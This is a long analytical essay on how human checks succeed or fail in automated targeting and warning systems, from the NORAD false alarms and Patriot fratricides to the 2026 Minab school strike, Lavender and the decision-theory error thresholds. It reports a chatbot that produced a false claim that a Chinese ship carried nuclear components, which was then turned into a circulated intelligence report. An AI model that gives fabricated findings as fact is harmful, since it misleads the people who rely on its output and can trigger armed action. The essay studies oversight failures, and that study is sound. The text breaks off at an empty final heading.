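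*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls Petrov's decision not to alert his superiors risky. Petrov could not order a launch, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates his role when it credits him alone with preventing a retaliatory one. He supplied information to people who would have had to make further decisions, and nobody knows what they would have decided. The political conditions, though, were closer to the ones Sagan worried about. A few weeks later, the Soviet Union put strategic nuclear forces on alert in a war scare that lasted months.

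Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because it didn't match what he expected a real attack to look like. NORAD's officers had reasoned similarly, but they could also check the warning against direct sensor data immediately. Petrov was right in 1983, but his reasoning would have failed against an enemy who opened with a few missiles.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Of the six cases, the Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq most resemble current targeting software. Patriot's computer classifies each object the radar tracks, partly by its flight path. A crew can order each launch or use an automatic mode in which the computer launches interceptors unless someone stops it.

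Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar screen marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight towards the battery. Such missiles home in on radar signals. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and killed both men in the Tornado.

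The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry, which named eight contributory factors. The error began with Patriot's classification criteria, which its programmers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The criteria therefore covered a wide range of flight paths, including the one the Tornado followed as it descended to land. The board thought they should have been much narrower and reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

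The crew also appeared to have a second source of information. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal triggers an automatic identifying reply from equipment on board an aircraft. The Tornado did not reply. But a missing reply was also one of the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify hostile missiles, so it did not independently confirm the symbol on the screen.

The board concluded that the Tornado did not respond because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, which would not necessarily have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working. The Patriot battery could query that mode, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have given the Tornado another chance to identify itself, if the fault had left that mode working.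 Procedures for flying without IFF existed, but the crew could follow them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

The crew could not easily reach other people who might have recognised the Tornado, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They talked to battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its battalion, not that the computer fired by itself.

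A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The board found that its track would probably have lost the missile classification as its flight path changed. However, the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. A crew that waits for more information about a real anti-radiation missile may be killed before getting it, but firing early left no time for a temporary misclassification to clear.

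The second shootdown killed a US Navy pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 fighter. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot had misidentified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was misidentified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been misidentified as a ballistic missile. The public summary does not specify whether a crew member ordered the launch against the F/A-18 or the computer made it in automatic mode. The full report is classified, and its task force warned that it often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

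In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot had first mistakenly tracked the pilot's aircraft.

The task force identified three general weaknesses. First, the encrypted IFF mode had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot batteries, radar planes and warships did not share and match their data nearly as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, crews ran the system largely on automatic and had learned to trust its software.

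Designers had good reason to automate Patriot for a heavy missile attack, when a crew might not keep up. But in 30 days of war in Iraq, it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, and the task force put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one.

The task force wanted crews to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Tornado case shows why that support matters, because the crew already had the power to hold fire, and more authority would not have given them the missing codes, a better radio link or another minute. The British recommendations focused more on information, including that every aircraft should confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off and that every kind of IFF failure should trigger a cockpit warning.

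Neither inquiry concluded that the Army should have switched Patriot off. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The task force counted eight of the interceptions as successful and the ninth as probably successful, and called the missile defence a "substantial success".

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly, whereas in the Patriot cases a computer misidentified the aircraft. Iran Air Flight 655 was flying to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. Two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it about seven minutes after take-off and killed all 290 people on board.

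The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking with weapons control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had told their captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

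The mistake probably began when a sailor reported a misleading military IFF code, which investigators thought had come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The Vincennes was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the airliner did not answer radio warnings. Once the crew believed they faced a fighter, several of them misread or misremembered the data that contradicted this. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. The commander of the nearby frigate Sides judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

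The system's design contributed to the failure, as did the people using it. The ship's large screens did not display altitude. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive figures on a small display during a battle. The correct information was in the system, but Rogers depended on other people to find and report it accurately.

A fully automatic system would have spared the airliner if it had a rule against firing at climbing aircraft with civilian codes, although an attacker could learn to imitate one. Aegis had no such rule in 1988, and its crew identified the aircraft. The case shows that a person can introduce a fatal error into a chain that holds the right data, and a comparison that counts only machine errors would miss it.

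### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US trading firm whose software sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the new orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. The function should have stopped once it had filled an order, but an earlier software change had kept it from receiving the count of completed trades, so it continued buying and selling.

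In about 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's software turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The company lost over $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error and named the old function, but the firm had not designed these messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but did not know which part of the software to stop. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there as well and increased the losses.

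Knight's staff had far longer than the Patriot crew's one minute, and they were not under attack. But they had no automatic limit to halt the orders and no procedure for shutting the system down before they understood the fault.

### What can these cases prove?

The times for these cases measure slightly different things, since some alerts continued after officers had recognised the error.

| Case | Time | Other information available | Result |
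|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | 3, 6 or 8 minutes, depending on the account | Satellites and radars | Fighters took off; no attack order |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | About 30 minutes until the alert ended | Direct sensor data; other posts' screens | Bomber crews started engines, then stopped |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | His idea of a real attack; ground radars | He reported a false alarm |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | A poor radio link; no IFF reply | Two deaths |
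| Vincennes, 1988 | About 7 minutes | Correct data in the ship's own system | 290 deaths |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Error emails and the trades themselves | Loss of over $460 million |

In the false alarms that ended well, people had evidence against the machine's output and used it. The time available does not explain the outcomes alone, since Rogers had about as long as NORAD's officers in 1979, and Knight's staff had longer than either. Independent information therefore seems very important, but six incidents that differ in so many other ways are not enough to establish how important.

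These cases are also not a fair sample, because a near miss enters the record only when someone catches the error and someone writes it down. If officers had dismissed a correct alarm about a harmless Soviet test, the case would have drawn little attention. There is no count of the times when automation alone would have been right, or when a person overruled it and made things worse without anyone noticing.

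Nuclear warning is an extreme case because no one has ever attacked the United States or the Soviet Union with nuclear missiles. With a base rate of zero, an officer who declared every alarm false without looking at the screen would have been right every time. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, a memo to Carter, Brzezinski (1978) counted seven false alarms since 1960 and noted that NORAD had expressed no confidence in any of them. NORAD was right all seven times, but these cases did not test whether it would have recognised a real attack.

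Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who dealt so well with stray data in June 1980 could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. A good record of rejecting alarms could therefore reflect either skill or growing disbelief in the alarms.

Sources differ on the number of false alarms. Brzezinski's memo gives seven in about 18 years. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 and the first half of 1980 alone, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. They went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers, only four times. GAO's list has five because it includes 6 June. One of the four was held in October 1979, after a radar in Oregon misidentified an old rocket body as a submarine-launched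 missile. This is probably the alarm described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, after which Brzezinski's military assistant wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

An error rate based on the seven alarms would therefore differ greatly from one based on the 147 conferences. Computer and communications faults are even harder to count, because NORAD kept no records of them before June 1980. Its spokesmen guessed that such faults produced false information two or three times a year.

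The Patriot evidence is better because it includes nine occasions when the system engaged real missiles. But we can't judge the crews without knowing how often they saw a friendly aircraft classified as a missile and held fire. If they saw ten such tracks and fired at two, they would have caught 80% of the errors, but if they saw only those two, they would have caught none. Either case fits the loss of two aircraft, yet they would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the human check was worth having.

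## What has gone wrong since AI entered targeting and intelligence work?

Three incidents in 2026 involved newer technology than the hand-written rules of Patriot and Aegis: a US missile strike on a school in Iran, a false US intelligence report about a Chinese ship, and a Russian drone strike in Ukraine. Most of the detail about the two American cases comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so it is less reliable than the published inquiries into the older accidents.

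### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. US targeting records listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. The fullest account is Bloomberg's September reconstruction, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

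Early press reports of the death toll ran higher than most later counts, with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) giving at least 175 in March. Most later totals are just above 150, but the number of children ranges from about 120 to 168. Aydogan's (2026) *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* cites Iranian state media for 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. *Schools Under Fire* cites Iranian authorities for a total of 156. Amnesty International also counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy next to it. A UN fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Berliner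 Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

### An old label in the target database

The error entered the chain years before the war. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the IRGC base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In December 2025, dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting.

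After the site changed, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the school building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports this, citing people briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings.

At least one analyst had noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. Bloomberg revealed this in June, in a report the Los Angeles Times ran as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database.

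That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people to type in changes. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Stale records were a known weakness well before Maven became central to US targeting. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old.

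The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls and the pitch had appeared. Newer images would have helped, but someone who looked closely at the old ones, or compared them with earlier ones, could probably have seen that the building had become a school.

### The checks that could have caught it

The most direct check was a warning about old data. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development system flagged records that analysts had not updated for years, and that a senior officer had to approve any such target before it could go on the strike list. Three sources said that senior commanders approved some of these targets despite the warning. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for speed, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

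Before the war, analysts had been trying to update thousands of records. They started with mobile targets and the sites that most threatened US forces, such as missile positions and aircraft. That order made sense for protecting those forces, since a launcher can move within hours. But it left fixed sites for last, where a building's use could have changed without anyone updating the record.

A warning that appears on a large share of records also becomes easy to ignore. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 targets carry one, and that five of the 500 have become civilian sites. An officer who rejects every flagged target gives up 495 valid ones to avoid five mistakes. Rechecking all 500 would be sensible, but at two hours each it would take 1,000 hours, or about 42 analysts working eight-hour shifts for three days. These numbers are invented, but they show that the warning could only work if commanders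 also supplied the people and time to recheck targets.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's findings, diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly beforehand, leaving only days to assess and approve these targets. Maven helped make this possible by cutting much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The school was entered into Maven under its old classification, and the software included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

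Some people at Central Command expected Maven to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg's sources could not explain where that expectation came from. It is also hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which commanders set aside warnings from a targeting system. The staff who relied on Maven may not have seen the warnings, or the warnings may not have carried over from one system to the other. Better software could keep warnings from being lost, but it would do little about a commander who has seen a warning and decided to go ahead.

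Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders took part in the usual human reviews, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. This closely resembles the earlier stale-database example, in which a second reviewer adds almost nothing because both reviewers rely on the same wrong entry. A lawyer's reasoning about an attack on an IRGC naval facility can be correct even if there is no such facility at the site.

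Two further checks might have brought in new information, but it isn't clear whether anyone used them. One is target vetting, an optional procedure for testing the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. The other is a final review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who sees an anomaly can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images and identify changes.

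### The missing civilian-harm team

Central Command had also lost most of the staff who worked to limit harm to civilians. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built teams that mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, estimated who might be present and proposed less dangerous ways to attack. About 200 people once did this work across the Pentagon. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed civilian-harm staffing in May 2026.

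Nobody from the team looked at the Minab site, both because of the cuts and because of a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. The team's reviews had become routine in recent years, but no rule required them.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. Their judgment covers many operations together, and even the officials who investigated this particular error are unsure whether the team would have caught it. The team had a better chance than most of the other reviewers, because mapping the civilian surroundings means looking at what is on the ground now, and the school was easy to find. Its details appeared in Iranian business listings, and journalists identified the building as civilian from open sources alone, according to a legal commentary on Völkerrechtsblog. But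 one remaining adviser could not have mapped the surroundings of 1,000 targets in a few days.

### Did people or software cause the error?

Six months before Bloomberg's reconstruction, Albergotti (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the intelligence staff who build target lists over many years and who missed or failed to record the changes at Minab. They also said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for a long time.

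The two accounts agree on where the error began but differ over what happened afterwards. Bloomberg's sources are better placed to know the later events, because they took part in the investigation and spoke when it was nearly complete. They claim that people relied on Maven too much, a form of automation bias, and that it helped produce so many targets that there was little time for each. They don't claim that Maven misidentified the school, and both problems can occur even when software works as its makers intended.

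Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than an analyst and could have found the school through a simple internet search. That is plausible if someone has told the software to look. As far as is known, nobody had told Maven to do so, and it handled the target without stopping it.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts confirmed to Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They also said that users of tools like Maven often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. If so, Palantir could be right about its legal duties, but each side could still have thought the other was checking the data, leaving a dangerous gap.

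The role of language models is even less certain. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. No public evidence shows that Claude or any other model suggested the school as a target, and Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI was involved.

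### What changed after the strike

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it leaves open how many anomalies they caught, how many errors they miss and how many valid targets they question. The functions will help most if they use sources that the target database doesn't draw on. Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

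Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In his view, targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. New software would not replace analysts the military no longer trains.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A preliminary review had concluded by early March that US forces were probably to blame, and the investigating officer, an Air Force general from outside Central Command, submitted his findings in April. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime, and said the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

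In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials meant to hold back the investigation report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing, so it could delay the deadline by not declaring the work complete. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), a legal analysis of 17 November, still relied on the evidence available to outsiders. The Pentagon had apparently not released the report by early December.

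The report could show who saw the warnings about old data, whether Central Command carried out target vetting, what Maven displayed about the site, and how many other targets on the first day's list had outdated classifications.

### The report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and The Indian Express summarises what their four sources told them.

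An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report, which the military distributed.

The second use may have done as much harm as the first. An analyst who reads a chatbot's answer knows where it came from and may doubt it. Officers who receive the same claim in a finished intelligence report have good reason to assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. This is close to the scenario Hehir warned about, although the report led to a planned boarding, not a strike.

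The analyst could most easily have caught the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest. A second analyst could also have asked for the evidence before the report went out. It isn't known whether anyone was supposed to do this. Officials told CNN that parts of the military and the intelligence community use different AI systems under different rules, with no common guidelines. Some also said that the spread of AI pressures analysts to produce reports faster, which leaves less time for such comparisons.

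Officials took a closer look at the intelligence only when armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. More experienced analysts then checked the information behind the report and found that it didn't support the claim. Even a careful rereading of the report would probably not have been enough, since it presumably gave the false cargo as a fact.

The circumstances also helped people catch the error. Preparing to board a ship takes time, a possible confrontation with China attracts senior attention, and a single ship is much easier to examine closely than one building on a list of more than 1,000 targets. The same people might well have missed the same error in a routine report about something less alarming.

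One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". The sources had reason to be alarmed, but that claim is one person's guess about how China would have responded. A boarding that found ordinary cargo might have led only to a diplomatic protest.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or an internal government system. If a standing procedure required the closer look, the military can expect that check to work again, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky. Another source said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how many or whether anyone had acted on them.

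### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone struck Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, after its software reportedly chose the target. If that is right, any misidentification happened at the last step before impact, too late for a person to catch it.

People still launched the drone and decided beforehand what kinds of object its software should look for. Such decisions can limit the damage, for instance by restricting attacks to an area without civilians, but the people making them don't see the particular object the drone later selects. A person watching through the drone's camera could have acted as a check, provided the radio link held and the drone accepted stop commands.

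It is also harder to say what counts as an error here. Software that mistakes a civilian car for an army vehicle has failed by its makers' standards. But if the people who launched the drone were content for it to hit anything in the area, the software did what they wanted and the fault is theirs. The damage can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know what the software had learned to recognise and what instructions the crew gave it, and would need good evidence that the crew did not pick the target by remote control.

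### Why none of these cases measures the effect of removing a check

People approved the strike on the school and stopped the boarding of the ship, while in Zaporizhzhia nobody is reported to have chosen the final target. These cases don't show that more human involvement is safer, because the school strike passed through more human reviews than most military decisions do. The clearest difference between the two American cases is that someone checked the claim about the ship against its original sources, while the reviewers of the school strike seem to have trusted the existing classification. The NORAD officers of 1979 and 1980 also avoided disaster by consulting evidence outside the faulty system.

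Measuring the value of a check requires comparing similar decisions made with and without it. The Minab strike doesn't allow that comparison because too much changed at once. Central Command had lost most of its civilian-harm team, commanders set aside warnings, Maven sped up the work, and the number of targets was exceptionally high. Any one of these might have been decisive, but it's also possible that none was, since the wrong classification had already passed several reviews in quieter years. The 2021 Kabul strike also followed a misidentification, and it happened before the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams and made Maven central to its operations.

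The totals are also missing here, as they were for the Patriot crews. The public record doesn't show how many wrongly classified sites reviewers removed from the Iran target list. The ship is one known success, but an unknown number of other false reports may have gone through. Zaporizhzhia was a single attack, so it can't be compared with strikes in which a pilot chose the target under similar conditions without data on those strikes.

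Like the older accidents, these cases are a biased sample, because reporters have little reason to write about a chatbot that described a cargo correctly.

Studies of many strikes can avoid some of these problems. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The paper's title also links the introduction of AI to an increase in civilian harm. This is evidence against the claim that AI made US strikes more precise, but an increase over time doesn't by itself show that AI was the cause, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change in the same period.

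The Pentagon could make a better comparison with data it probably already has. Before the war, analysts refreshed some of the Iran target records and left others with their warnings in place. Investigators could sample each group and count how many sites were misidentified in the database. The refreshed targets were mostly mobile or especially dangerous, but by comparing only similar fixed sites, investigators could estimate how many errors the skipped re-checks would have caught.

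## How much error do commanders accept, and who sets the limit?

Every commander accepts some error, because waiting for certainty would mean never firing. Armies rarely publish how much they accept, and often nobody has written it down. The limit usually results from separate choices by lawyers, generals and the engineers who configure the software.

### When is acting worth the risk?

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a target is real, C_false the cost of attacking something that isn't a target, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real target alone. A commander who attacks is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of attacking is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of holding fire is p × C_miss. Attacking costs less when

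(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for firing is 90%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Conversely, an army with a 60% threshold for firing is implicitly treating a wrongful strike as only 1.5 times as bad as a missed target.

The evidence needed to justify an action depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a missed attack, so the same data can justify one action and not another. When false missiles appeared on Strategic Air Command's screens in June 1980, starting the bombers' engines did little harm, but bombers left parked during a real attack could have been lost. If losing them were 999 times as bad as a false start, crews should start the engines once the probability of an attack reaches 0.1%. An order to retaliate would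 need far stronger evidence.

The rule leaves out bystanders, who may die even when the target is real. If K is the expected harm from their deaths, the threshold rises to (C_false + K) / (C_false + C_miss). With C_false at 9 and C_miss at 1, a K of 0.5 raises it from 90% to 95%. Once K reaches 1, the same as C_miss, no level of certainty justifies the strike.

Comparing only attacking and holding fire leaves out the option of finding out more. If a target is 80% likely to be valid, and the loss is 9 for a wrongful attack and 1 for wrongly holding fire, then attacking has an expected loss of 1.8 and holding fire 0.8. A check that settled the question and added a loss of only 0.1 would be better than either. If a force removes the check, its commander has to choose between the two worse options.

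Nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does, and the rule can make a guess look exact. Commanders also have a conflict of interest, since their own soldiers suffer from missed targets while strangers suffer from wrongful strikes. I think the rule is still useful, mainly because it shows what a chosen threshold implies.

### Why a 10% error rate is not a 90% threshold

A system with a 10% error rate can still fail to meet a 90% threshold, because the threshold applies to each accepted case, while the error rate is an average over all of them.

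In a hypothetical example, software puts 1,000 people on a target list. For 800 of them the probability of being a real target is 97.5%, and for the other 200 it is 60%. The first group contains about 20 errors and the second about 80, so the average error rate is 10%. A commander with a 90% threshold should reject all 200 people in the second group, which would cut the error rate to 2.5% but also remove about 120 real targets from the list.

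### What the law and the rules of engagement require

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule probably also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified it. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but neither article gives a percentage for acceptable error.

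Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Halving a 20% error rate would spare 100 people per 1,000 flagged, while halving a 1% rate would spare five, so a precaution causing the same delay could be compulsory in the first case and optional in the second. On this reading, an army can't know its duties until it knows its error rate, so Wolf lists measuring that rate first among the possible precautions for choosing the features that mark someone as a target. He adds that using a method with an extremely high error rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack if human operators don't correct the errors.

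US rules of engagement have typically required positive identification, meaning "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military one. In 2013 President Obama set a stricter standard of "near certainty" for drone strikes outside active war zones. Neither phrase is precise enough for an engineer to set a threshold from it. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that an investigation into a strike like the one on the Minab school would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output.

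Requiring a human in the loop doesn't fill this gap. DiNapoli (2026) objects in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase sets no minimum for how much the person must contribute. An officer who studies a file for an hour and one who glances at it are equally "in the loop".

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet say what standard applies. A confidence of 0.94 would be enough if a wrongful strike were considered 9 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, but too low if it were considered 99 times as bad. The commander would also need to know whether the ally had ever checked the software's confidence scores against results.

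### Who may accept a safety risk?

For accidents, the Pentagon has a much clearer system. Its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, uses a matrix of a possible mishap's severity and probability to rate the risk as High, Serious, Medium or Low. Any mishap that could kill someone is in the most severe category. On the standard's sample scale, such a mishap is a High risk if its probability over an item's life is at least one in 1,000, a Serious risk if it is lower than that but at least one in a million, and a Medium risk if it is below one in a million.

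A more senior person must sign off on each higher level of risk. Hardware AI Review's *What Is MIL-STD-882E?* lists the programme manager as the authority for Medium risks and the program executive officer, who oversees several programmes, as the authority for Serious ones. High risks go to the service's top acquisition official. According to Air Force slides for a National Defense Industrial Association conference (NDIA, 2015), if a High risk is discovered in aircraft already in service, the fleet is grounded until that official accepts the risk.

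Edition E is still in force. AcqNotes dates the current version to 27 September 2023, and a US Air Force supplement of May 2026 cites it. A working group had identified 62 gaps in it by 2024, according to later NDIA slides, which also mention plans for an edition F.

If engineers applied the standard's sample scale to each recommendation, a targeting tool that wrongly marked one person in 1,000 for attack would be a High risk. The scale fits this use poorly, because it covers the whole life of an item and the standard was written largely with hardware such as aircraft and ammunition in mind. The standard also covers software but requires less rigorous work on software that only informs an operator than on software that acts by itself. That difference is reasonable if the operator checks the software's output, but an operator who approves nearly everything provides no real check.

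### Lavender

The best-known error rate in AI targeting comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, describes a system that marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Other journalists and researchers have had no access to the system, and the Israeli military disputes much of the account.

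According to those officers, Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It looked for the same characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Possible characteristics included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential target. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which drew on the same interviews, reports that the list peaked at 37,000 names.

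One officer said the number changed constantly depending on "where you set the bar". When the definition of a Hamas operative was broad, the system also flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Whoever changed that definition was deciding who could be killed, even if it looked like a technical setting.

Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, reportedly cross-checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that the system was 90% accurate. The army then approved it for sweeping use. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This figure is rough because the unit may have drawn its sample when the threshold for marking people was different.

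The 90% accuracy figure can also be checked against the pre-war size of Hamas's military wing, which US and Israeli estimates put at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. Even if Lavender had found all 30,000, the other 7,000 names on its peak list of 37,000, or 19%, would have been other people's. Many of them could have been members of Islamic Jihad, and the estimates may have been too low. Lavender could have been 90% accurate at the peak only if at least one of these explanations is true or membership was defined more loosely.

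One of the officers said he spent about 20 seconds checking each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups were thought to have no female operatives. At that speed, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, so 26 people could finish them in one eight-hour shift. At 20 minutes per target, it would take more than 1,500 people to finish in one shift.

In passages that Common Dreams reprints, the same officer said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a suspect had passed on to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". Checking for a male voice could catch some errors, but probably not these, because all of these people would pass the check.

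### What the 10% leaves out

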